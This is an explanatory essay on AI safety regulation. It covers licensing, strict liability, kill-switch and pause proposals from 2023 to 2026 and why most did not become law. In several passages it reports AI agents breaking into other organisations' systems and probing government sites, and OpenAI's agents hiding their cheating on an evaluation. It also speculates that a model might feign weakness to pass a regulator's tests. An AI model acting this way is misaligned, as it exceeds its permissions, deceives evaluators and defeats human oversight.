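# Licensing, strict liability, kill switches and pauses: the AI safety proposals of 2023 that did not become law

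## What was proposed and what counts as becoming law

In 2023 AI safety advocates, the heads of some AI laboratories and several US senators proposed that governments take direct control of the most powerful AI models. Companies would need a licence to build or release one, pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful, keep a working means of shutting their models down, or pause the largest training runs. By December 2026 no American AI statute imposed any of these duties. The states that legislated chose lighter rules on disclosure, incident reporting and audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the heaviest state bills had failed while more moderate ones became law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reported that there was still no single, comprehensive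 federal AI law in October 2026.

Several of the stronger ideas, though, appear in bills now before Congress. The pattern also has partial exceptions, the most important being an export-control order of June 2026 that restricted two named models without relying on any AI statute.

The proposals date from 2023 because ChatGPT, released the previous November, had shown people outside the field how fast the technology was moving. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, openly argued for licensing powerful models. An open letter asked laboratories to pause, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework, the European Union hurried to fit generative models into its AI Act, and governments met in Britain for an AI Safety Summit. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold of training computation for identifying frontier models, and CSIS describes that threshold as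 still the reference point for most state bills. By 2026, however, the federal government was actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### Which companies the rules would reach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. "Among the most capable" is too vague for a statute, so bills use measurable proxies for capability.

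The most common trigger for a rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The threshold is usually 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, estimates that only three models had passed that mark by May 2026, with about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports the worry that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models and miss small ones that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training.

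Some bills add a cost test. New York's RAISE Act exists in two versions. The one the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to models above 10^26 operations whose computation cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models that cost more than $5 million and were made by distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one.

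The amended version, which the New York State Senate printed as S. 8828, keeps the 10^26 figure but replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training and earned $200 million would have had every duty in the original act. Under the amended act, it must submit a short report on each model and give notice of serious incidents, and the clause that sets the main penalties does not apply to it.

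### Five degrees of control

Take an imagined developer, Tern, with $2 billion in revenue and a new frontier model that it wants to release on 1 March.

The mildest form of control is a disclosure law, which requires developers to publish or report what they do about safety but not to get approval. The amended RAISE Act is mostly a disclosure law. Tern must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk and how it responds to the results. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its tests on that model and say how far outside evaluators took part. If a critical safety incident follows, Tern has 72 hours to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York cannot use the act to stop the release, but its attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and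 $3 million for each later one. Tern violates the act if it breaks its own framework, so it has to do somewhat more than publish. But Tern also writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within thirty days.

Registration makes filing a condition of doing business. The amended New York act also requires it: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's running costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. Unlike a licensing body, the office has no power under the New York State Senate text to turn Tern away because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a very small sum for Tern.

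In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks the developer's work. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used it. A Michigan bill would have an auditor check each year that the developer had obeyed both the law and its own safety protocol. Tern would have to open its records, and a bad audit could embarrass it or help somebody sue it, but the release could still go ahead. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026, however, calls for audits that verify federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a failed audit blocked the release, the auditor would have something close to a licensing power.

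Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved the company or the model, and lets the authority withdraw approval later. Tern files its test results, and if the authority refuses or has not decided by 1 March, Tern cannot release the model. Tern has to persuade the state that the model is safe enough, whereas under disclosure, registration or an ordinary audit it can go ahead without persuading anyone.

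Under a prohibition, a developer has no licence to apply for. The ban can cover a whole class of models or only those that fail a standard. The RAISE Act as passed took the second approach, barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant at least a hundred people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. No official would have examined Tern's model beforehand. Tern would have judged the risk itself, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to ask a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million ($30 million for a later violation). So although prohibition is at the top of the scale, a developer under this kind is freer to release a model than one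 still waiting for a licence.

### Who pays afterwards

Liability rules instead allow the release and determine who bears any resulting loss. Suppose an attacker uses Tern's model to break into a hospital group, which loses $10 million. Nobody can find the attacker. A court assigns 30% of the responsibility to Tern and 70% to a bankrupt software firm that built the hospital group's assistant on Tern's model.

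Under negligence, Tern is liable only if the hospital proves that Tern failed to take reasonable care in testing and guarding the model. Under strict liability, Tern owes its $3 million share however careful it was. Joint and several liability lets the hospital recover the whole $10 million from Tern, which may then try to get $7 million back from a firm that has no money. A legislature can combine joint and several liability with either negligence or strict liability. Developers fight the combination with strict liability hardest, because it makes Tern pay $10 million for an accident that it took every reasonable step to prevent. A statute can also reduce the risk with a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits or penalties if it meets a stated standard.

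Neither version of the RAISE Act gives victims a new right to sue or changes existing remedies. In September 2026, the idea under discussion in Congress was closer to negligence than to strict liability. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care".

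### Shutdowns and halts

"Kill switch" can mean either a shutdown capability, which is a developer's technical ability to stop a model it controls, or an emergency order, which is a government's command to a developer to restrict, suspend or shut down a model. If a law requires only the capability, Tern decides when to use it. Under a law that allows emergency orders without requiring the capability, officials may order something Tern cannot do, for instance when it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and thousands of people run their own copies.

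The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, contains both. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Companies that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Under a bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for such an order, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

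A moratorium bans training or releasing certain models for a set time or until a condition is met. A conditional halt is a developer's own commitment to stop if a stated risk level is reached without adequate safeguards. A moratorium on training runs above 10^26 operations would stop Tern on the first day whatever its tests showed, while a conditional halt would stop it only if its tests showed the stated level of risk and it lacked adequate safeguards. The amended New York act does not require a conditional halt, but if Tern wrote one into its published framework, the state could apparently fine it for breaking that commitment, at least until Tern amended the framework.

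American politicians also used "moratorium" in 2025 for a proposed ten-year federal bar on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. That proposal was a form of pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft of September 2026 revived pre-emption and would have let the federal government block unsafe models as well as override state AI laws.

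### From a paper to a law in force

News reports often call a proposal "AI legislation" long before it binds anybody.

| Stage | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy paper | A proposal from a company, think tank or campaign | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 (CNA) |
| Congressional framework | Principles that a member of Congress announces, usually without statutory text | Cantwell's six-part framework, October 2026 (MeriTalk) |
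| Introduced bill | Statutory text that a member has filed | AI Kill Switch Act, in committee in November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast) |
| Bill passed by a legislature | Text that both chambers have approved and the governor or president has not yet signed | RAISE Act, June 2025 (Phillips-Robins and Singer) |
| Signed law | Enacted text, whose duties may start later | Amended RAISE Act, March 2026 |
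| Law in force | Duties that apply now | California's SB 53, since January 2026 |

Most bills do not become law. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on everything from deepfakes to hiring, and enacted almost 150 of them, or about one in eight, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). In Congress, a bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the two-year term, so the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act will have to file it again if it has not passed by early January 2027.

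In New York, a bill's text may still change after the governor signs it. Under a practice called the chapter amendment, the governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill that changes it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) explains that, as far as the group knows, this agreement is informal and has no legal force, and that the original remains the law until the governor signs the second bill. In *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, Bragg and Mellins (2024) calculated that by early 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul had used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven, twice her predecessor's rate. They add that once headlines have announced a new law, campaigners find it hard to revive interest in whatever the governor cut.

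Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms on 19 December 2025 and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement repealed the whole original article. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction, and it cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. It also introduced registration and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

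The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. By a simple count, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement, so on paper New York seems to have had a binding prohibition on dangerous releases for about a week. Probably nobody acted on it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) was already advising developers in January to prepare for the agreed version and a 2027 start.

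### The test for "became law"

In the cases that follow, a proposal counts as having become law if it survives in enacted law as a binding provision aimed at developers of frontier models. "Enacted" means signed, so the amended RAISE Act qualifies even before its duties begin, but its abandoned prohibition does not. "Binding" excludes voluntary arrangements such as the June 2026 executive order, which lets companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models. General law that also applies to AI companies, such as ordinary negligence, does not count because it is not aimed at frontier developers.

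The test is strict, and some measures are hard to classify under it. New York's registration rule meets the test as a registration requirement, though it resembles a licence. Illinois's audit duty also meets it, and is more demanding than anything in California's law. The June export-control order does not, because it rested on powers that Congress did not create to regulate AI developers. The order still had a more immediate effect than any of the state statutes. CNA reports that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

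## The call to pause training

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. By early May, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the companies did not agree quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the organisers did not want to stop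 AI research in general or the use of products already on the market.

A statute would have needed a clearer threshold. The letter covered models "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQ covered models "larger" than GPT-4, but a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of computation used to train it, so a rival could not have known for certain which of its own training runs exceeded the threshold.

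The prominent signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. A few DeepMind researchers also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories did not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose companies would have had to do much of the pausing.

Three weeks later, in April, the Future of Life Institute published a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists its seven recommendations: mandatory outside audits and certification, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaked models, funding for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content. None is a moratorium. The paper mostly describes the regulation that should follow a halt like the one the institute had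 called for in March.

No government imposed the halt. On 30 May, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023), the organisers complained of "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". When the six months ended, they could point to a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). President Biden's order that October required developers above its compute threshold to report to the government, but did not stop them from training anything. Britain held its AI safety summit in November.

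### The case for a moratorium

The argument in the letter has roughly five premises, and some of them have aged better than others.

1. Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. People still disagree about how likely this is. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump calls the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. The argument does not need Scholz's odds, though. A small chance would be enough if the loss were large and permanent.

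2. Developers cannot reliably control what they build. In 2023 this was largely a prediction. By September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some of these incidents began with badly configured tests. That explains how the models got out, but it is not very reassuring about the companies' control of them.

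3. Competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. The heads of the companies have more or less confirmed this. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did, as quoted in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

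4. Extra time would make the next models safer. The evidence here is thin. Developers did write safety protocols over the next three years without pausing, and the 2026 breaches happened anyway. Perhaps they needed more time. But they might equally have spent six quiet months writing the same documents, and researchers may not be able to find the faults of a more capable model until somebody has trained it.

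5. Governments can make a halt stick. The letter offers human cloning, changes to the human germline (heritable genes), gain-of-function research on pathogens, and eugenics as technologies that society has held back. None of these had hundreds of billions of dollars of investment behind it. On the other side, very few companies can afford a frontier training run, so a regulator would have few companies to watch.

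The second and third premises are much stronger than they were in 2023. A moratorium also depends on the last two, and most objections to it are objections to one of those two.

### Rivals, inspectors and the end date

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would keep training. Trump treats AI as a race with China that America is winning. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding law over voluntary commitments, but it does not address competition from China.

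A better reply distinguishes domestic rivals from foreign ones. A statute would bind every developer in the United States on the same day, so OpenAI would not fall behind Anthropic by obeying it. Foreign developers could keep training, and the longer the pause, the more they could catch up. If American companies are a year ahead, a six-month pause would halve their lead. An open-ended pause could eliminate it unless other countries join or export controls slow their developers. The objection is therefore weaker against the 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause, than against a pause with no fixed end.

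Critics also doubt that anybody could verify compliance. Large training runs are at least hard to hide. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^25 operations would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 29 days. A government that tracked chip sales and electricity use could find a cluster of that size, and the institute's recommendation to regulate access to computing power would help. But 2,000 chips could finish the same run in under five months, and it is difficult to tell from outside a building whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one, so inspectors would have to go inside. Congress could order inspections of American companies, and whistleblowers would help, but inspecting Chinese data centres would require a treaty, and none exists.

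Another objection is that the first models trained after a pause could be a much bigger jump than any that would have come without it, because chipmakers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods in the meantime. Suppose the computing power a company can put into one model doubles every six months. After a six-month pause, the first new training run would be twice the size of the last one. After a three-year pause, it would be 64 times the size, and developers would have had no practice with anything in between.

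Supporters can answer that a regulator could lift a moratorium in steps, letting each training run be only somewhat larger than the last. The 2023 letter quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced laboratories might agree to limit how fast their training computation grows. Governments could also restrict the hardware, as Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed in March 2026 in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He had announced the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, citing the letter. Without either measure, a long pause could easily make the eventual jump in scale more dangerous.

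Finally, nobody has a good account of when a pause should end. Six months is a clear limit, but there was no reason to expect the safety work to take that long. "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" suits the purpose better, but no existing test could establish it, so the pause might never end. Supporters can fairly reply that drug companies also have to wait until they have shown that a product is safe. Drug regulators, however, know what a successful trial looks like. Until AI has a comparable test, the end date will be a political decision.

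### The weaker form: stop if the tests go badly

A conditional pause avoids part of this problem because development stops only if a particular model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023, promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

The idea spread to most of the industry in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments, published by the British government, required each company to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own results, and no authority could penalise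 a company that went ahead anyway. In 2025, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta and OpenAI repeated the promise. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous for its safeguards.

Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy that contained it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Seoul text has no such exception.

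Suppose that Tern, the imagined developer, finds that its new model is dangerous and that it has no adequate safeguard. The old kind of pledge would require Tern to stop, but the new kind lets it continue if a competitor is close behind. If that competitor has the same policy and finds the same danger, it may continue too, because Tern is also close. Two companies that would both rather stop can therefore both keep going. This illustrates the third premise of the 2023 letter, and it suggests that voluntary halts are likely to fail when several companies reach a dangerous capability at about the same time.

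State law may add to the problem by giving developers a reason to put fewer promises in their frameworks, since New York could fine them for breaking those promises.

### Slowing down returns to the agenda

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Over the following weeks, the laboratories began to stop some of their training.

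OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in late September and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

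These pauses showed that a company can interrupt an expensive training programme at short notice, which some people had doubted. But they were partial, and each company set its own terms for resuming. None of them tested the harder question of whether competitors would pause at the same time.

Amodei took up that question on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk all agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion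 to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). This step was probably easy because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its rivals.

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were unimpressed. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Sanders wanted more than a slowdown and compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff who ought to brake, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

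### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development temporarily. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but that was when the bill was announced. The senator's press release of that date calls the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. In mid-September WLRN still listed it among bills awaiting formal introduction.

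The definition of superintelligence also changed between the two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The release that accompanied the bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system also counts if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The newer wording is sensibly narrower, since a prosecutor could have argued under the first definition that some models on sale in 2026 already matched people across a broad range of tasks.

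The bill's reach is still wide, because it also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the July incident, so on a literal reading the deception item might already cover existing models. Some confusion about the bill seems to come from this list. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes superintelligence itself as the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems or resist shutdown, but the sponsors define it differently.

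The pause applies to a larger and more familiar group, advanced AI systems, defined as models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust this threshold each year. Epoch AI estimates that about eighteen models had reached it by May 2026, compared with three at 10^26. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (further train) a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Taken literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a released model even to remove a safety fault, unless the bill makes an exception for repairs.

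The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. This is easier to check than "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it measures a department's progress, not the safety of any model. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and writing minimal rules. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations "we will only encourage superintelligence". He wants neither the pause nor the new regulator, but he would have to build the regulator to end the pause.

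After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get the department's final approval before public release. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist. The bill goes well beyond what the companies had promised, although Sanders's office presented it as holding them to their word. They had promised to stop if a model proved too dangerous, but the bill would stop them before that point and let them restart only under a licence.

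Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, did not. The group's Brendan Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

In November the bill was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. But Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of their agenda on the first day.

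Other Democrats' proposals focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Crowell & Moring report that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Khanna's moratorium would cover only that capability, so developers could keep training large models that lack it. Someone would still have to decide which models those are, and Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI heavily in their own research. Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

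## Federal licensing in Congress

The Sanders-Casar bill would let companies resume training only under a federal licence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed licensing to the Senate on 16 May 2023, less than two months after the pause letter. He was testifying before a Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had joined the call for a pause.

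Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for the two or three rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The government would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model has to pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards. The standards would give the agency a clear reason to refuse a licence, and its power to refuse would stop a company from releasing a model that failed the tests.

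Altman was vaguer about which models would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set was an amount of training computation, which would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on a model's abilities, and offhand suggested two, manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields, rather than for what models could do at the time. He said that this might take a long time. So he was asking Congress to license OpenAI's future products but, apparently, not GPT-4.

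Marcus wanted a process closer to drug approval. Before offering a model to a hundred million people, a company would have to make a safety case that convinced qualified outside reviewers the benefits outweighed the harms. A monitoring agency could recall the model later if it caused problems.

The senators were receptive. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and wanted an agency that could put a bad AI company out of business. Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, all Democrats, also supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Only Montgomery resisted, as IBM wanted rules that existing agencies could enforce for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. When Graham pressed her, she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence.

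### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Licensing was the first of its five headings, and the framework described the whole licensing scheme in one paragraph (AGORA's archived copy, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

| Question | The framework's answer |
|---|---|
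| Who needs a licence? | Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition |
| Who grants it? | An independent oversight body whose staff follow strict conflict-of-interest rules |
| On what conditions? | The company registers information about its models and maintains programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting |
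| Who checks? | The oversight body, which can audit applicants; state attorneys general might share enforcement |
| What test result is good enough? | None given |
| When can the body refuse or revoke a licence? | None given |
| How long can it take to decide? | None given |

The conditions concern what a company does, not how dangerous its model turns out to be. If Tern, the imagined developer, tested its new model and found that it could help an amateur make a pathogen, Tern would still meet the testing condition on a literal reading, because it has a testing programme. The senators can hardly have wanted that result, and they presumably expected a later bill to set a standard for how dangerous a model may be, but a licensing law depends on that standard more than on anything else.

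The paragraph also leaves unclear whether the licence belongs to the company or to each model, and whether a company needs it before training or only before release. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the stricter version, in which only licensed companies could work on such models. The framework's text requires these companies "to register", which is a weaker term than its heading suggests. By naming GPT-4, the framework also covered a product that OpenAI was already selling, which made it wider than Altman's scheme in one respect.

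Hawley seems to have wanted a fairly mild form of licensing. He told Axios that summer that it would be more about disclosure, with "some guardrails in order to get the license", and that he did not want a regime so onerous that only major companies could comply. That is closer to registration with audits than to Altman's agency with its pass-or-fail tests, so the two men might well have disagreed about the bill even though both supported licensing.

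CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, responded that Congress would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted companies to address. Anna Lenhart, a former IBM ethics lead, welcomed the framework but told WIRED that she could not see how one body would have enough expertise to oversee everything from self-driving cars to housing. Her objection applies most strongly to the framework's second category, high-risk uses, because an agency that licensed only the largest general-purpose models would need a narrower range of expertise.

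Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, but the year ended without one. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, later answered many of the open questions in a draft permit system, but Congress did not take it up.

### The companies disagree

Microsoft backed Altman within weeks. Its blueprint called for a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products). Like Altman, Microsoft thought capability was the right test, but it proposed using computing power until someone worked out how to measure capability. Google and IBM preferred to rely on the agencies that already oversee each industry, and IBM warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for AI's complicated supply chain. Meta had not taken a position.

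Paul Barrett of New York University doubted that the enthusiasm would last. He told Axios that once specific legislation appeared, the companies would find every proposal not quite right, as social media companies had.

### No agreed test

The best objection to licensing in 2023 was that nobody knew what a model should have to do to get a licence. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a newsletter article from the week of the hearing, complained that Altman and his allies had not explained how their scheme would work. Democrats and Republicans would agree that disinformation is bad, for example, but disagree sharply about what counts as disinformation. The article also cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who said that requiring a licence to generate political speech would probably be unconstitutional.

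A narrower test avoids much of this. Both parties would reject a model that helps people make biological weapons, and Altman's examples were mostly of that kind. But the article's other point applies even to a narrow test. If the worry is that advanced AI will deceive people, a dangerous model might pretend to be weaker and safer than it is until the regulator approves it. That possibility was speculative in 2023, but a regulator would have to take it seriously after the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating on an evaluation.

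Marcus's drug analogy is only partly helpful. A drug company asks for approval to treat a particular condition, and the regulator can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. A general-purpose model has no particular condition to treat, and its developer may change it several times a year. Marcus's safety case therefore relies on judgement. The developer explains why the model is safe enough, and experts decide whether they believe it. An agency could start doing that without waiting for a perfect test. But the experts would have a great deal of discretion, and companies would find it hard to predict what they would accept.

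Licensing need not cause much delay for a company that already tests carefully. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after finishing its training, so a regulator could have done a six-month review alongside that work without holding up the release. The same review would badly slow a company that released a new model every two months.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, found that technical and institutional limits could prevent disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing from achieving their purposes, or even make matters worse. That counts against licensing, but also against treating disclosure as a safe default, since both need somebody in government who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Mistakes matter more under licensing, because the agency may block a harmless model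 or officially endorse a dangerous one.

### Incumbents, open models and computing power

Many people suspected that Altman wanted licensing because his rivals would struggle to get a licence. If a licence cost $10 million in tests, staff and lawyers, it would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million training run but double the cost of a $10 million run. Altman's answer was a threshold high enough to exempt start-ups, researchers and small open-source projects. Blumenthal told Axios that there was a way to let companies with fewer resources comply, but he did not say what it was.

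A high threshold exempts a $10 million company from licensing until it wants to compete with OpenAI. Then it has to pay for a licence and, perhaps more importantly, wait for one. A start-up with three months of cash left would run out of money during a four-month wait that a rich company could get through.

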